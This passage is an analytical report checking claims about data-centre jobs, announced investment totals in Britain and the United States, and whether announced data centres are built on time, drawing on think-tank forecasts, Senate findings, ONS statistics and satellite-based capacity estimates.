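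The environmental think tank Verdant estimated in a forecast published on 9 September 2026 that all the data centres now planned in Britain would directly employ about 10,400 people, a quarter of techUK's 40,000, according to Eastern Eye. Its researchers studied 20 data-centre projects with public staffing information, using planning applications, company accounts, press releases and comparisons with other countries. They put current employment at under 4,400, or 8.6 jobs per megawatt, and expected some of the larger new sites to have as few as 1.6 per megawatt. The figures leave out construction workers. The engineers' institution IET reported that Verdant criticised techUK for extrapolating the 40,000 from older aggregate figures instead of basing it on employment at new facilities.

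TechUK defended its forecast, saying it was based on established methods and industry data. A government spokesperson said that the jobs-per-megawatt measure leaves out the wider value of computing and does not properly separate electrical capacity from actual consumption.

The complaint about capacity seems to be right. To get 8.6 jobs per megawatt from 4,400 jobs, Verdant would have divided by about 510 MW. DC Byte, a data firm cited in techUK's annex, put British capacity at 1,478 MW, so Verdant probably used average consumption for the existing sites. If the 1.6 refers to capacity, part of the apparent fall from 8.6 to 1.6 comes from a change of unit. Correcting this does not help techUK, because 4,400 jobs spread over 1,478 MW is about 3 per megawatt, roughly a third of the ratio in techUK's own model.

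The two totals also differ in scope, because Verdant counted projects that developers have already planned, while techUK's number includes growth up to 2035 that nobody has yet proposed. Verdant's total is still the better guide to the sites now going through planning, since it starts from staffing at particular projects. But 20 projects is a small sample, some of the data comes from press releases, and Verdant's 10,400 is a forecast, like the techUK number it criticises.

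Verdant also compared data centres with car plants, which it put at roughly 400 workers per megawatt, and hospitals, at over 3,600. These comparisons are less useful because the ratio mostly reflects the very large amount of electricity data centres use per worker. It can help a council decide who should get a scarce grid connection, but it does not measure what a site produces.

A third forecast comes from a model of US data-centre staffing built by Shon Hiatt and Angela Ryu of the University of Southern California. Alexander (2026), in *Experts claim Teesside data centre job figures 80 per cent lower*, applied the model to three projects on Teesside and in Blyth, the port next to Cambois. It predicted 80% fewer jobs than the developers had claimed, with a few dozen permanent posts instead of hundreds.

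### What seven companies told three senators

In December 2025, three Democratic US senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix about whether data centres raise household electricity bills, according to Senator Warren's office's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (2025). Jobs later became part of the inquiry. In their first replies, the companies promised to pay a "fair share" of electricity costs but did not explain how, according to Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026).

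The senators released their report in October 2026, and Popli (2026) broke the story for Time in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*. The report came from the offices of three senators, all from one party, and no committee had voted on it, although some coverage described it as an investigation by the Senate.

The report argued that developers stress construction jobs when they ask for tax breaks, yet several companies refused to give full figures for permanent staff. InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Time's article, does not identify these companies. Those that did answer reported about one permanent worker per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site, which uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would have 100 jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading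 public on AI data centers*.

One job per megawatt is a rule of thumb from a few companies, not backed by a list of sites. It is still good evidence, because a developer has no reason to understate its headcount to politicians who accuse it of employing too few people.

The senators also found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had regularly sought non-disclosure agreements during data-centre projects. These can stop local officials from discussing tax terms and electricity prices, which makes some job claims impossible to test. Microsoft told the investigators it would stop requiring such agreements from local governments, and Amazon announced a similar policy. Google and Meta would not end the practice locally. In a letter that Senator Warren's office released in January, Google had said its energy contracts were mostly confidential to protect competition, although regulators could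 review the prices.

The companies said little about jobs in their public replies. In a comment to reporters that TechSpot published in December, Digital Realty said digital infrastructure "creates high-paying jobs" but gave no number.

### A 100-megawatt site

The British industry also quotes a larger jobs-per-megawatt ratio. The renewable-energy trade body REA (2026) wrote that Slough's 675 MW of hyperscale capacity, some of it still in development, supports around 14,000 jobs. That is nearly 21 per megawatt, which probably includes jobs at suppliers.

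| Ratio | Jobs per MW | Jobs at a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' answers to the senators | 1 | 100 |
| Verdant, lowest for planned sites | 1.6 | 160 |
| Verdant's current staff over DC Byte's capacity | 3 | 300 |
| techUK's midpoints | 8.5 | 850 |
| Verdant, existing sites | 8.6 | 860 |
| REA, Slough, jobs "supported" | 20.7 | 2,070 |

A publisher who also chooses a multiplier can produce an even wider range of estimates without making an arithmetical error. The lowest ratio and the lowest multiplier in techUK's list give 145 jobs for the site, while techUK's ratio of 8.5 and the Loudoun multiplier give 19,000.

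For a new site of this size, 100 to 200 permanent jobs is the best-supported range. Most of the evidence for more jobs per megawatt comes from smaller, older data centres, which need a minimum crew even though they have few megawatts of capacity.

These staffing ratios don't measure how employment in a place changes after a data centre opens. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, compared counties where a first large data centre had opened with similar places where none had, and found a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. The effect depended on whether a cloud company had built the site for itself or a landlord had built it to rent out. The yearly estimates are noisy, and the study misses jobs at suppliers in other states. But unlike the announcements, it has a comparison group, and its estimate is far below the thousands of jobs in a typical press release.

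### The price of a job

American states compete for data centres mainly by waiving sales tax on equipment. A project above a state's minimum size pays no sales tax on equipment and machinery for years after construction (Fortune, 2026). The senators' report suggested this can be worth more to a developer than property tax relief, because GPUs alone account for about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data centre.

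If a 100 MW site buys $1 billion of exempt equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax, the state gives up $60 million in tax. That is $600,000 per job if the site creates 100 permanent jobs, or about $71,000 per job at techUK's ratio. The state loses more each time the operator replaces its chips.

Few people can do this calculation for a real state. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for disclosure of business subsidies, found that at least 14 states had failed to report the revenue they lose to exemptions, and several companies will not say how many people they employ. Without both numbers, no one can check whether an exemption creates enough jobs to justify its cost.

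It also matters whether the jobs would have come without the exemption. In early 2026 Virginia's Senate voted to end its state's exemption, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favour, while House Democrats wanted to keep it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the Republicans, Richard Stuart, said repeal would not slow construction "one iota". If he is right, the state is paying for jobs it would have had anyway.

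The exemption has a respectable defence that doesn't depend on jobs. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argued that a sales tax should fall on final consumers, and that states almost always exempt factory machinery for this reason. Servers are the machinery of a data centre, so on that view the state gives up no tax it should have collected, and dividing the "cost" by the number of jobs makes no sense. A governor who uses this argument can't also present the exemption as a way of buying jobs.

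### The case without site jobs

The strongest argument for building data centres concerns productivity much more than jobs. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, argued in an article that a nation gains from a data centre if other organisations become more productive by using it. It compared data centres with Heathrow, which is valuable mainly for the connections it provides, not the people it employs. It added that at national level the workers and capital a data centre absorbs are, if anything, a cost, because they could be doing something else. This reasoning follows the Treasury's Green Book, the official guide to appraising public projects, and undermines both sides of the argument about headcount.

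Some services need computers nearby. Finance and industrial control may need delays of no more than a few milliseconds, and hospitals and the armed forces may need their data to stay under British law. Cloud companies also copy data between neighbouring sites so one can take over if another fails. A large customer can bring forward fibre and grid upgrades that others then use. Ministers similarly argue that Britain would otherwise buy computing power back from abroad.

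Local government also gets tax revenue. REA put the business rates from Slough's data centres at over £30 million a year, or about £44,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would pay roughly £4.4 million a year. A council can check such a figure against its own rates records, so it is a better basis for a planning argument than a jobs total that relies on a multiplier.

Frontier Economics admitted that developers rarely measure the productivity benefits. It also warned against treating clusters of data centres as proof that they attract other business, since companies may all choose the same place for its power, connections and customers. *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reported that Andy Burnham, who had recently become Prime Minister, refused to back a moratorium and argued on 9 September 2026 that data centres "can be the magnet that clusters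 in other investment over time". He may be right about some places. Testing this would require comparing business investment and productivity in areas with and without new data centres, allowing for why developers chose each site.

### Companies that blame AI for job cuts

Ian Lavery, the MP who had asked Burnham for the moratorium, represents Blyth and Ashington, which includes Cambois. He said constituents were also worried about job losses from AI. Claims that AI caused job losses need the same checks as claims about new jobs, because they too usually come from employers with an interest in that explanation.

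When a company says it is cutting 1,000 jobs because of AI, an outsider can check that number against the staff numbers in its later accounts. The reason is much harder to check. Crediting AI makes a company sound efficient to investors, unlike admitting to falling sales or years of overhiring. Other companies have a motive not to mention AI, for instance if they are negotiating with a union. Some employers may be cutting their payroll to pay for chips, in which case the job losses are connected to AI even though software has not taken over anyone's work.

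Reports of such cuts can also be second-hand. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, pointed to layoffs at Atlassian, WiseTech and Telstra and said employers there largely claimed that AI had made the jobs redundant. A checker would read the exact words of each company's announcement, then look at what happened to the work. If a firm dismisses 300 customer-service staff, credits a chatbot, and advertises 250 similar posts overseas within six months, the chatbot can explain only a small part of the layoffs. If the calls now go to the chatbot, complaints are steady and the firm has hired nobody, its explanation is much more convincing. Even then, the chatbot may not be the cause if similar firms without one cut staff at the same rate.

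British labour data in 2026 can't settle the question. The household surveys and the survey of employers only count workers, and a fall in the total looks the same whether AI, high interest rates or a slump in orders caused it.

The statistics can still rule out very large claims. DSIT's estimate of the fall in digital jobs in 2024 is under 240,000 even at the top of its margin of error, so a claim that AI had caused a net loss of 500,000 digital jobs that year would be wrong. The survey could not confirm or refute a claim of 20,000. For a single employer, a checker can ask for headcount by team before and after the company introduced the AI system, and for the vacancies it has advertised since.

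## How much of the announced investment is new, committed and spent?

The jobs in these announcements depend on buildings, and in most cases the money for those buildings has not been spent yet. Governments' investment totals can also include old plans, trade targets and the same project under several names. President Donald Trump has claimed about $22 trillion of investment in the United States, and the British government has claimed £68 billion. Both numbers are much larger than the spending statisticians have recorded, but only the American one is clearly wrong.

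### From a promise to a payment

An investment normally starts as a pledge. The company's board then approves a particular project and its budget, and the company signs contracts with builders, chip suppliers and an electricity network, after which cancelling costs money. Construction comes next, and the payments appear as capital expenditure in the company's accounts and in national statistics.

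Some pledges come from people who don't control whether the money is committed or spent. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the European Union said that European companies "are expected to invest" another $600 billion in America through 2028. Steptoe, a law firm that reviewed America's trade deals in 2026, noted that company boards will decide whether this happens. Japan's pledge of $550 billion in investments, loans and loan guarantees from state-backed institutions is further along. In February 2026 Trump named the first three projects, worth $36 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Trump Unveils 36-B.-Dlr, 1st-Phase Japanese Investment* (2026). That is less than 7% of the total, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes tariffs, said even those three deals were not final.

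Official statistics cover only the last stages of an investment. The ONS, in its account of how data centres enter the British figures, wrote that it has no source for expected capital expenditure, so pledges and board decisions do not appear in them. Early fees for architects and lawyers count as investment only once the project goes ahead. The statistics record the developer's spending on the building under one heading and spending on servers under another, often for a different company. The published data do not separate any of this from spending on warehouses or office computers.

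### One project, three announcements

Suppose a data centre will cost £10 billion over five years, with £3 billion going to the building and its power supply and £7 billion to chips and servers. In January the developer announces a "£10 billion campus". In May the cloud company that will rent the building and install the chips announces a "£10 billion investment in British AI". In September a foreign state's investment fund, which is lending money to both, announces "£10 billion for Britain". Each organisation can defend its own press release, but an official who adds up all three will report £30 billion of investment for a £10 billion project.

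Statisticians would eventually record £10 billion of capital expenditure, at about £2 billion a year. None of it would be attributed to the fund, which would only be lending money for the construction. If the developer had already announced £4 billion of the work under the previous government, only £6 billion would be new. The £30 billion headline would then represent £6 billion of new plans and, after a year, about £2 billion of spending.

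A power plant in Ohio could also be counted twice. Fox (2026) reported in *US Megaprojects* that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm SoftBank, pledged $33 billion in March 2026 for a gas-fired plant there. The plant is also by far the largest of the three projects in the first $36 billion of Japan's $550 billion, so adding SB Energy's pledge to Japan's total counts $33 billion twice.

Public grants can also be counted twice. In 2024 the British government gave private companies £0.7 billion in grants for digital infrastructure, and the companies' recorded investment already includes that money. The ONS warned readers not to add the two together. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to list sites instead of announcements, with one cost for each site.

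### The White House list

Trump has quoted an investment total since the day after his inauguration in January 2025, when it was nearly $3 trillion. On 1 December 2026 he said about $22 trillion was being invested "right now", according to News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026). The White House's public list of projects, currently on a page called *The Trump Effect*, has always added up to much less than the totals he quotes.

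PolitiFact made the comparison in May 2025 (Jacobson and Czopek 2025, *Has Donald Trump secured $10 trillion in investments for U.S.?*) and again in December (Jacobson and Karmia 2025, *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments*). CNN made it in October 2025. The economist Justin Wolfers added up the list again in 2026 (Wolfers 2026, *How to Spot a Fake Trillion*).

| Date | Trump's figure | White House list |
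|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | close to $10 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| October 2025 | $17 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
| December 2025 | $18 trillion to $22 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| October 2026 | $21 trillion | $11.3 trillion |

The White House declined to explain the difference to CNN and did not respond to PolitiFact. FactCheck.org's *Trump's Growing Exaggeration of U.S. Investments* reports that in May 2025 Trump suggested the total might include "some of the ones we haven't heard about yet".

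The claim that $22 trillion is being invested now is inaccurate. News Made Clear, a little-known outlet, found that all business investment in US buildings, equipment and intellectual property came to about $7.94 trillion from January 2025 to September 2026. That total covers domestic and foreign companies in every industry. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the US national accounts by adding the seven quarterly figures and dividing by four, since each figure is given at an annual rate.

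Trump sometimes words the claim more cautiously. In November 2025 he spoke of money invested "or committed to invest", according to CBS News' *Trump touts over $20 trillion in new U.S. investments*. A list of commitments could support that wording, but the White House's own list adds up to about half the claimed total.

### What the White House counted

Much of the list is trade. Qatar's entry is $1.2 trillion, more than five times the country's annual output, and the White House called it an "economic exchange", not a one-way investment. India's $500 billion is a target for annual trade with America by 2030, and seems to include India's exports to America as well as its imports.

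Other entries repeat earlier plans. The memory-chip maker Micron is listed at $200 billion, but a spokesman told CBS News that the company had announced $120 billion of that in 2022. Only $3 billion of the $16 billion entry for the chip maker GlobalFoundries was new. In July 2025, when the company investments on the list totaled $2.6 trillion, Reuters reviewed them and traced $1.3 trillion to Joe Biden's presidency, according to Firstpost's *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment, WH lists just $2.6 tn*.

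The White House listed $1 trillion for Japan, counting a total as new investment. Japan's prime minister had offered to raise Japanese investment in America to $1 trillion, but FactCheck.org noted that Japanese companies already had $783 billion invested there, so the offer was worth about $217 billion.

Apple's pledge, originally $500 billion, included taxes and the salaries of existing employees, according to the BBC's *The reality behind Trump's incredible investment claims*. Pledges also look bigger when they cover many years. The United Arab Emirates has ten years to invest its $1.4 trillion, which works out to $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of its annual output. The list also contained mistakes. CBS News found that it counted a $3 billion pledge by the food company Kraft Heinz twice.

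### Bloomberg's $7 trillion

Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, did the most detailed audit. In November 2025 it reviewed the 137 projects on the list and accepted about $7 trillion as real investment pledges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025). The Cato Institute and The Daily Beast's *Trump's Big Investment Brag Is Off by About $14 Trillion* give the breakdown.

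| Part of the $9.6 trillion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Trade targets and gas purchases | $2.3 trillion |
| Company purchases and other spending that is not investment | about $0.3 trillion |
| Company pledges for AI | $2.9 trillion |
| Other company pledges | about $0.6 trillion |
| Foreign pledges for specific projects | $0.128 trillion |
| Foreign pledges to future investment funds | $0.9 trillion |
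| Foreign pledges with no stated use | $2.5 trillion |

The first two rows make up the $2.6 trillion that Bloomberg rejected. It accepted the rest as the right kind of promise but did not confirm that the money was new or would arrive. Bloomberg also warned that many pledges belong to overlapping projects, so it is hard to tell how much the White House counted more than once. For example, the list includes $500 billion for Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and another $500 billion that the chip maker Nvidia pledged for AI infrastructure. Stargate will presumably buy many of its chips from Nvidia, so some of the money may be counted twice.

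AI accounts for about 83% of the company pledges. The AI pledges are probably the firmest part of the list, because the companies were already spending heavily before they made them. Fox, who works for a Financial Times business that sells investment data, counted 54 American data-centre projects of more than $1 billion each, announced between January 2025 and May 2026. They total $311 billion, about a ninth of the $2.9 trillion. Timing explains part of the difference. Meta's $600 billion, for instance, runs through 2028, and the company may not have chosen every site yet.

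The AI investment pledges are hard to credit to Trump's tariffs. The Cato Institute argued that the data-centre boom relies on imported equipment that the tariffs largely exempt. Reporters had described plans for Stargate in March 2024, eight months before the election, but an OpenAI spokeswoman said a deal of this size came together only because investors were enthusiastic about a Trump presidency.

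The foreign pledges are much weaker. In November 2025, less than 4% of the money was tied to a specific project. Steptoe's later review used a different list, the Commerce Department's $9.49 trillion of trade and investment deals. It classed at most $4.12 trillion as investment in America and found that officials had tied $217.7 billion of that, about 5%, to named projects. The two reviews used different rules, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to progress.

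Steptoe also calculated that delivering the $4.12 trillion over ten years would take $412 billion a year, almost 30 times what foreign companies spent on entirely new sites in America in 2025.

### How much was new?

In May 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the announcements would cause about $134 billion in extra investment, the BBC reported. The estimate fell to as little as $30 billion when they left out projects with foreign government backing and allowed for plans that might fail or would have happened anyway. The White House list stood at roughly $5.3 trillion at the start of June, so the higher estimate was about 2.5% of that.

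Goldman's estimate depends on judgements about what companies would otherwise have done. The BBC's own check, which needed fewer assumptions, found that about a third of the 62 investments then on the list included plans that were at least partly under way before Trump took office.

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told the BBC that "no amount of pointless nitpicking and hairsplitting" could disprove that Trump's policies were working, and that many companies had credited him. Desai told CNN that the media would look foolish once the commitments became factories. An analyst at the bank ING gave Desai some independent support, saying the tariff threats had been a catalyst for drug companies to plan more manufacturing in America.

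But companies and governments had reasons to flatter the president. Apple got tariff relief after its pledge, and the United Arab Emirates got access to advanced AI chips, according to The Daily Beast. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank that supports free trade, told the BBC that a firm benefits as soon as it announces an investment and may never have to make it.

Desai's better argument, in the Daily Herald's *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*, is that the president can raise tariffs again on countries that break their promises. That threat makes these pledges more credible than ones with no penalty attached. But the pledges are still imprecise, and it is hard to punish a country for missing a target that never had a schedule.

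Spending data since then are mixed. CBS News reported that total private investment in 2025 was heading for about $5.4 trillion, some $100 billion more than the year before. The increase is close to Goldman's higher estimate, but the AI boom alone could explain it. Foreign direct investment was flat in the first half of 2025 and then roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, according to News Made Clear, although the figure includes profits that foreign-owned firms kept in the country. Spending on factory construction was 21.4% lower in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Foreign money may therefore be arriving, but not yet as the wave of factory building that Trump describes.

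### A total from Riyadh

Leaders want one figure to announce at the end of a summit, so the totals are often round. When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, the two governments announced $600 billion of Saudi investment in the United States. Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) found that the items on the White House's list added up to only $282.8 billion. Nearly 30% of that was technology investment "in both countries", some of it from American companies such as Google and Oracle. When asked for the rest, the White House repeated the $600 billion figure.

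In November 2025 Saudi Arabia raised the pledge to about $1 trillion. There is little evidence so far that it is being delivered. Steptoe found that the package includes a large amount of American exports, which are sales to Saudi Arabia, not Saudi investment. Researchers at the Peterson Institute judged that the kingdom could meet its targets "with some difficulty", but noted that the commitments are not binding. Saudi Arabia had earlier promised to buy $400 billion of American goods, but bought less than a quarter of that in Trump's first term.

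### Britain's £68 billion

Unlike the American total, the UK Government's £68 billion came with no list to audit. It counts pledges since January 2025, so it probably includes the £14 billion from Vantage, Nscale and Kyndryl. An outsider can't tell how many sites the rest covers or whether any are counted twice.

The obvious comparison is with the ONS's measure of investment in digital infrastructure. In August 2026 the ONS put it at £11.2 billion for 2025, down £0.5 billion (4.0%) from 2024. The £57 billion difference between the announced figure and the ONS's does not show that money is missing, for several reasons.

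The £11.2 billion is one year's spending, while companies may take five or ten years to spend the £68 billion. A firm that made its pledge in late 2025 would have spent almost none of it by December.

The definitions differ too. The ONS figure covers telecommunications companies as well as firms that store and process data, so it includes broadband cables and phone masts. Broadband is a large part of it, since the telecoms regulator Ofcom estimated that providers invested £6.8 billion in their fixed networks in 2024. Some pledges also include spending the ONS would not count as investment, such as the cost of running data centres in Amazon's £8 billion.

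The ONS measure also has gaps. Statisticians assign each business to an industry by its main activity, so if a property company owns a data centre, its spending counts as real estate and is left out of the £11.2 billion. That could be a serious omission when landlords build many of the sites. The measure also excludes cooling systems, power distribution equipment and server racks. For other assets, the ONS consulted people in the field and estimated what share counts as infrastructure.

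The figures are research into a new method. The ONS advised caution with them and wrote that they "should not be used for policy- or decision-making". The warning applies to ministers' critics as much as to ministers.

The August figures could support at least three headlines. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* explained that the total was about three times the £3.6 billion given by the old measure because the ONS had widened the definition. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI's growth contributions questioned* reported the rise from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024. A third headline could have reported the 4% fall from 2024 to 2025. All three are accurate, but someone who saw only the £11.2 billion figure might think that spending had tripled.

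Although the total fell, its hardware component rose by 54.6% in 2025 to £0.7 billion, the highest since 2006, and the ONS thought data centres were the likely reason. The overall fall is therefore poor evidence that the AI build-out has stalled, but £0.7 billion is also very small compared with £68 billion.

Barbour ABI, a firm that tracks construction projects, put current British data-centre investment at £1.75 billion a year, and industry experts who used its data predicted £10 billion a year by 2029. Even at £10 billion a year, £68 billion would take nearly seven years to spend. However, Barbour ABI's figures may leave out most of the chips, in which case annual spending would be higher and the £68 billion would take considerably less time to spend. The £68 billion therefore cannot be checked against these figures, though it is not obviously false.

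### What pledges are good for

Pledges are still worth collecting because they are available years before the spending data. The ONS has no figures on planned investment, and grid operators and councils can't wait until 2030 to find out how much power or housing a region needs. Suppliers and rival firms can also learn from an announcement where a company thinks demand is going.

Pledges can show the direction of investment even when the amounts are too high. Fox counted 50 American projects of more than $1 billion in 2023, 69 in 2024 and 105 in 2025, and their combined value rose from $143 billion to $501 billion. Some of the later projects will fail, and tariffs gave companies a new reason to announce projects. But the count uses the same minimum size each year, so a doubling in two years probably reflects some real change in plans. The White House list can't show a trend this way because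 officials added trade deals and old projects over time.

The most useful pledges name a site, a sum, a date and an investor. In 2025 the property consultancy CBRE applied a similar test to large drug companies' pledges to invest in America. It estimated that only 10% of the money came with detailed amounts and locations, and that about half of the announcements covered investments the companies had already disclosed. An outsider could run the same test on the £68 billion if the department released its list of projects.

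## Do the announced data centres get built on time?

Outsiders can often see a delay coming once a developer has named a site and an opening date, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build, needs permits, and is big enough to see in satellite images. Many projects open late, and some of the most ambitious have never started construction. But developers have cancelled far fewer projects than the headlines of 2026 suggested, and those headlines need the same checks as the announcements.

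### Watching from outside

Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and American developers normally need an air-quality permit for them. The application often lists the number of generators, the number of buildings and the owner. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, searches local permit databases for these documents, according to its *Methodology*. Backup power is only a rough guide to a site's capacity, because some of the largest AI sites have much less of it than they would need to run at full power.

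Equipment orders are mostly private, but a permit application can show that a developer has not yet placed them. An application for a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use lists 34 gas turbines from two makers, "depending on availability for purchase". Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, treat this as a warning sign because turbines can take years to arrive. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction. Large transformers can take up to five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026).

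Grid applications are weaker evidence, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), most of them from data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand. Speculative applications slowed after Texas began to require a fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the applicant controlled a site.

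Satellite images are better for checking progress. Free, low-resolution images arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, and show cleared land and finished roofs. In commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, a researcher can count the fans on a cooling unit. But a finished roof doesn't prove that the computers inside are running, so a few firms fly drones with thermal cameras to detect the heat.

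Drone flights can also show that a site has opened early. An industry database listed a 52 MW unit at Red Oak in Texas as under construction, with a start date of 28 February 2026. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, found the unit already running on 21 January. SynMax charges $1,000 for a flight, so a local newspaper could afford to check a single site.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's size

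A company may announce a 1 GW campus and open only a tenth of it. Epoch AI's public tracker estimates how much capacity has been built, mainly from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can do.

Epoch's researchers count the cooling units in an image, then the fans on each one. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these counts and measurements into cooling capacity. Two formulas do the rest:

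IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity the computers can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

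In an image of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard rates of three gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4.396 kilowatts per ton, that is 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

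The model matches other figures less closely. Where Epoch could compare it with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figure was 77% to 118% of that estimate. Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW will usually have between 71 and 140 MW. The true errors may be slightly larger than these, because Epoch adjusted the model after comparing it with some of the reference figures.

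The method can also fail badly. Epoch's researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first put the site at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

Epoch estimates a data centre's cost from its capacity, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $26 billion of that goes on servers and networks, and $12 billion on the building, land and utilities. Readers can use this ratio to check the scale of a pledge. At that rate, the $2.5 billion that Nscale announced for Britain would pay for about 66 MW of IT power.

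On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database lists a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. It is good evidence about a named site, but it can't show how many announcements fail because it leaves out most of the failures.

### Sightline's count of late projects

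By February 2026, the market research firm Sightline Climate (renamed Currence in June 2026) was tracking 777 data centre projects of more than 50 MW announced since the start of 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. Latitude Media (2026) reported that 110 of the projects Sightline tracked were due to open in 2025 and that 26% of those were late. Developers moved the opening dates of another 10% with little notice.

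It isn't clear whether the 26% refers to capacity or to projects. Sightline's own *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that 26% of expected capacity had slipped, while *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (OK Energy Today, 2026) quotes the firm giving the same percentage for projects as well. Twenty-six per cent of the 110 projects would be about 29 sites, whereas 26% of the capacity could be a handful of very large campuses, with nearly everything else on time.

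QTS, the company building at Cambois in Northumberland, is easier to check than some developers because it publishes the status of its projects. It has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that capacity was still under construction in February 2026 despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

For 2026, Sightline counted about 140 projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW of capacity. About 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had no visible construction. Judging from the record for 2025 alone, Wang wrote that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% of the capacity came late.

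Sightline's construction data implied that more capacity would be late than it had forecast. It put typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not started by late February 2026 could not open before early 2027. On that reasoning, all 11 GW that had not started, or 69% of the total, would be late. Either Sightline had missed some construction or its forecast was too optimistic.

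### How a forecast became "half are cancelled"

Sightline Climate's own wording of the forecast became firmer before others repeated it. The headline on Wang's post, "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize", gave only the top of the range. In its press release of 5 March, Sightline Climate (2026) presented the forecast as something its analysis had "found".

On the first day, news outlets added that some projects might be cancelled. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported on 24 February that about a third of the year's data centres would be late "or may never be built at all". Yet Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects, about 1% of the 777 on its list.

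The story became American on 1 April, when Bloomberg published an article about the country's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, which were 12 GW due in 2026 with about a third under construction. Other outlets then changed the claim in different ways:

- Tom's Hardware reported in its text that close to half of planned American builds were "projected" to face delay or cancellation, but put the claim in the past tense in its headline.
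- TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide forecast to the United States. It also gave the capacity with no sign of progress as 16 GW, when Sightline's figure was 11 GW.
- TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* combined the American and worldwide totals into "12-16GW".
- Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, wrote that projects without construction "could, and likely will be, canceled".
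- Tech4Gamers' *50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled* dropped the delays from its headline altogether. It also gave the capacity of all American data centres as 4 GW, apparently mistaking the third of 12 GW under construction for everything the country already had.

The last figure is easy to refute. Vincent (2026) reported in *CBRE* that the main American data-centre markets alone had 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026.

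In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the forecast as a "recent" outlook from Currence, with the same 777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW. Currence is Sightline's new name, and a reader who didn't know that could have thought two firms agreed.

In October, local television stations ran the claim under a headline asking why "nearly half of all planned projects" were late or cancelled. KIRO 7's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), from a Seattle station, came from ProLift, a rigging company, and its summary names ProLift as the source of the finding. KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), from Colorado, credits Stacker, which supplies articles to news outlets. Sightline's forecast covered one year, but the headline referred to "all planned projects".

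### Other numbers near 50%

Several other organisations published similar percentages, which made the claim look well supported. Zou and Taylor, the founders of Currence, made a second claim in June in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. The Register reported an estimate from the investment bank Jefferies, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* covered a satellite study by SynMax for the Financial Times. Oxford's Smith School published a paper with the financial firm Marex. The consultancy AlixPartners (2026) surveyed the industry, and The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quoted Goldman Sachs.

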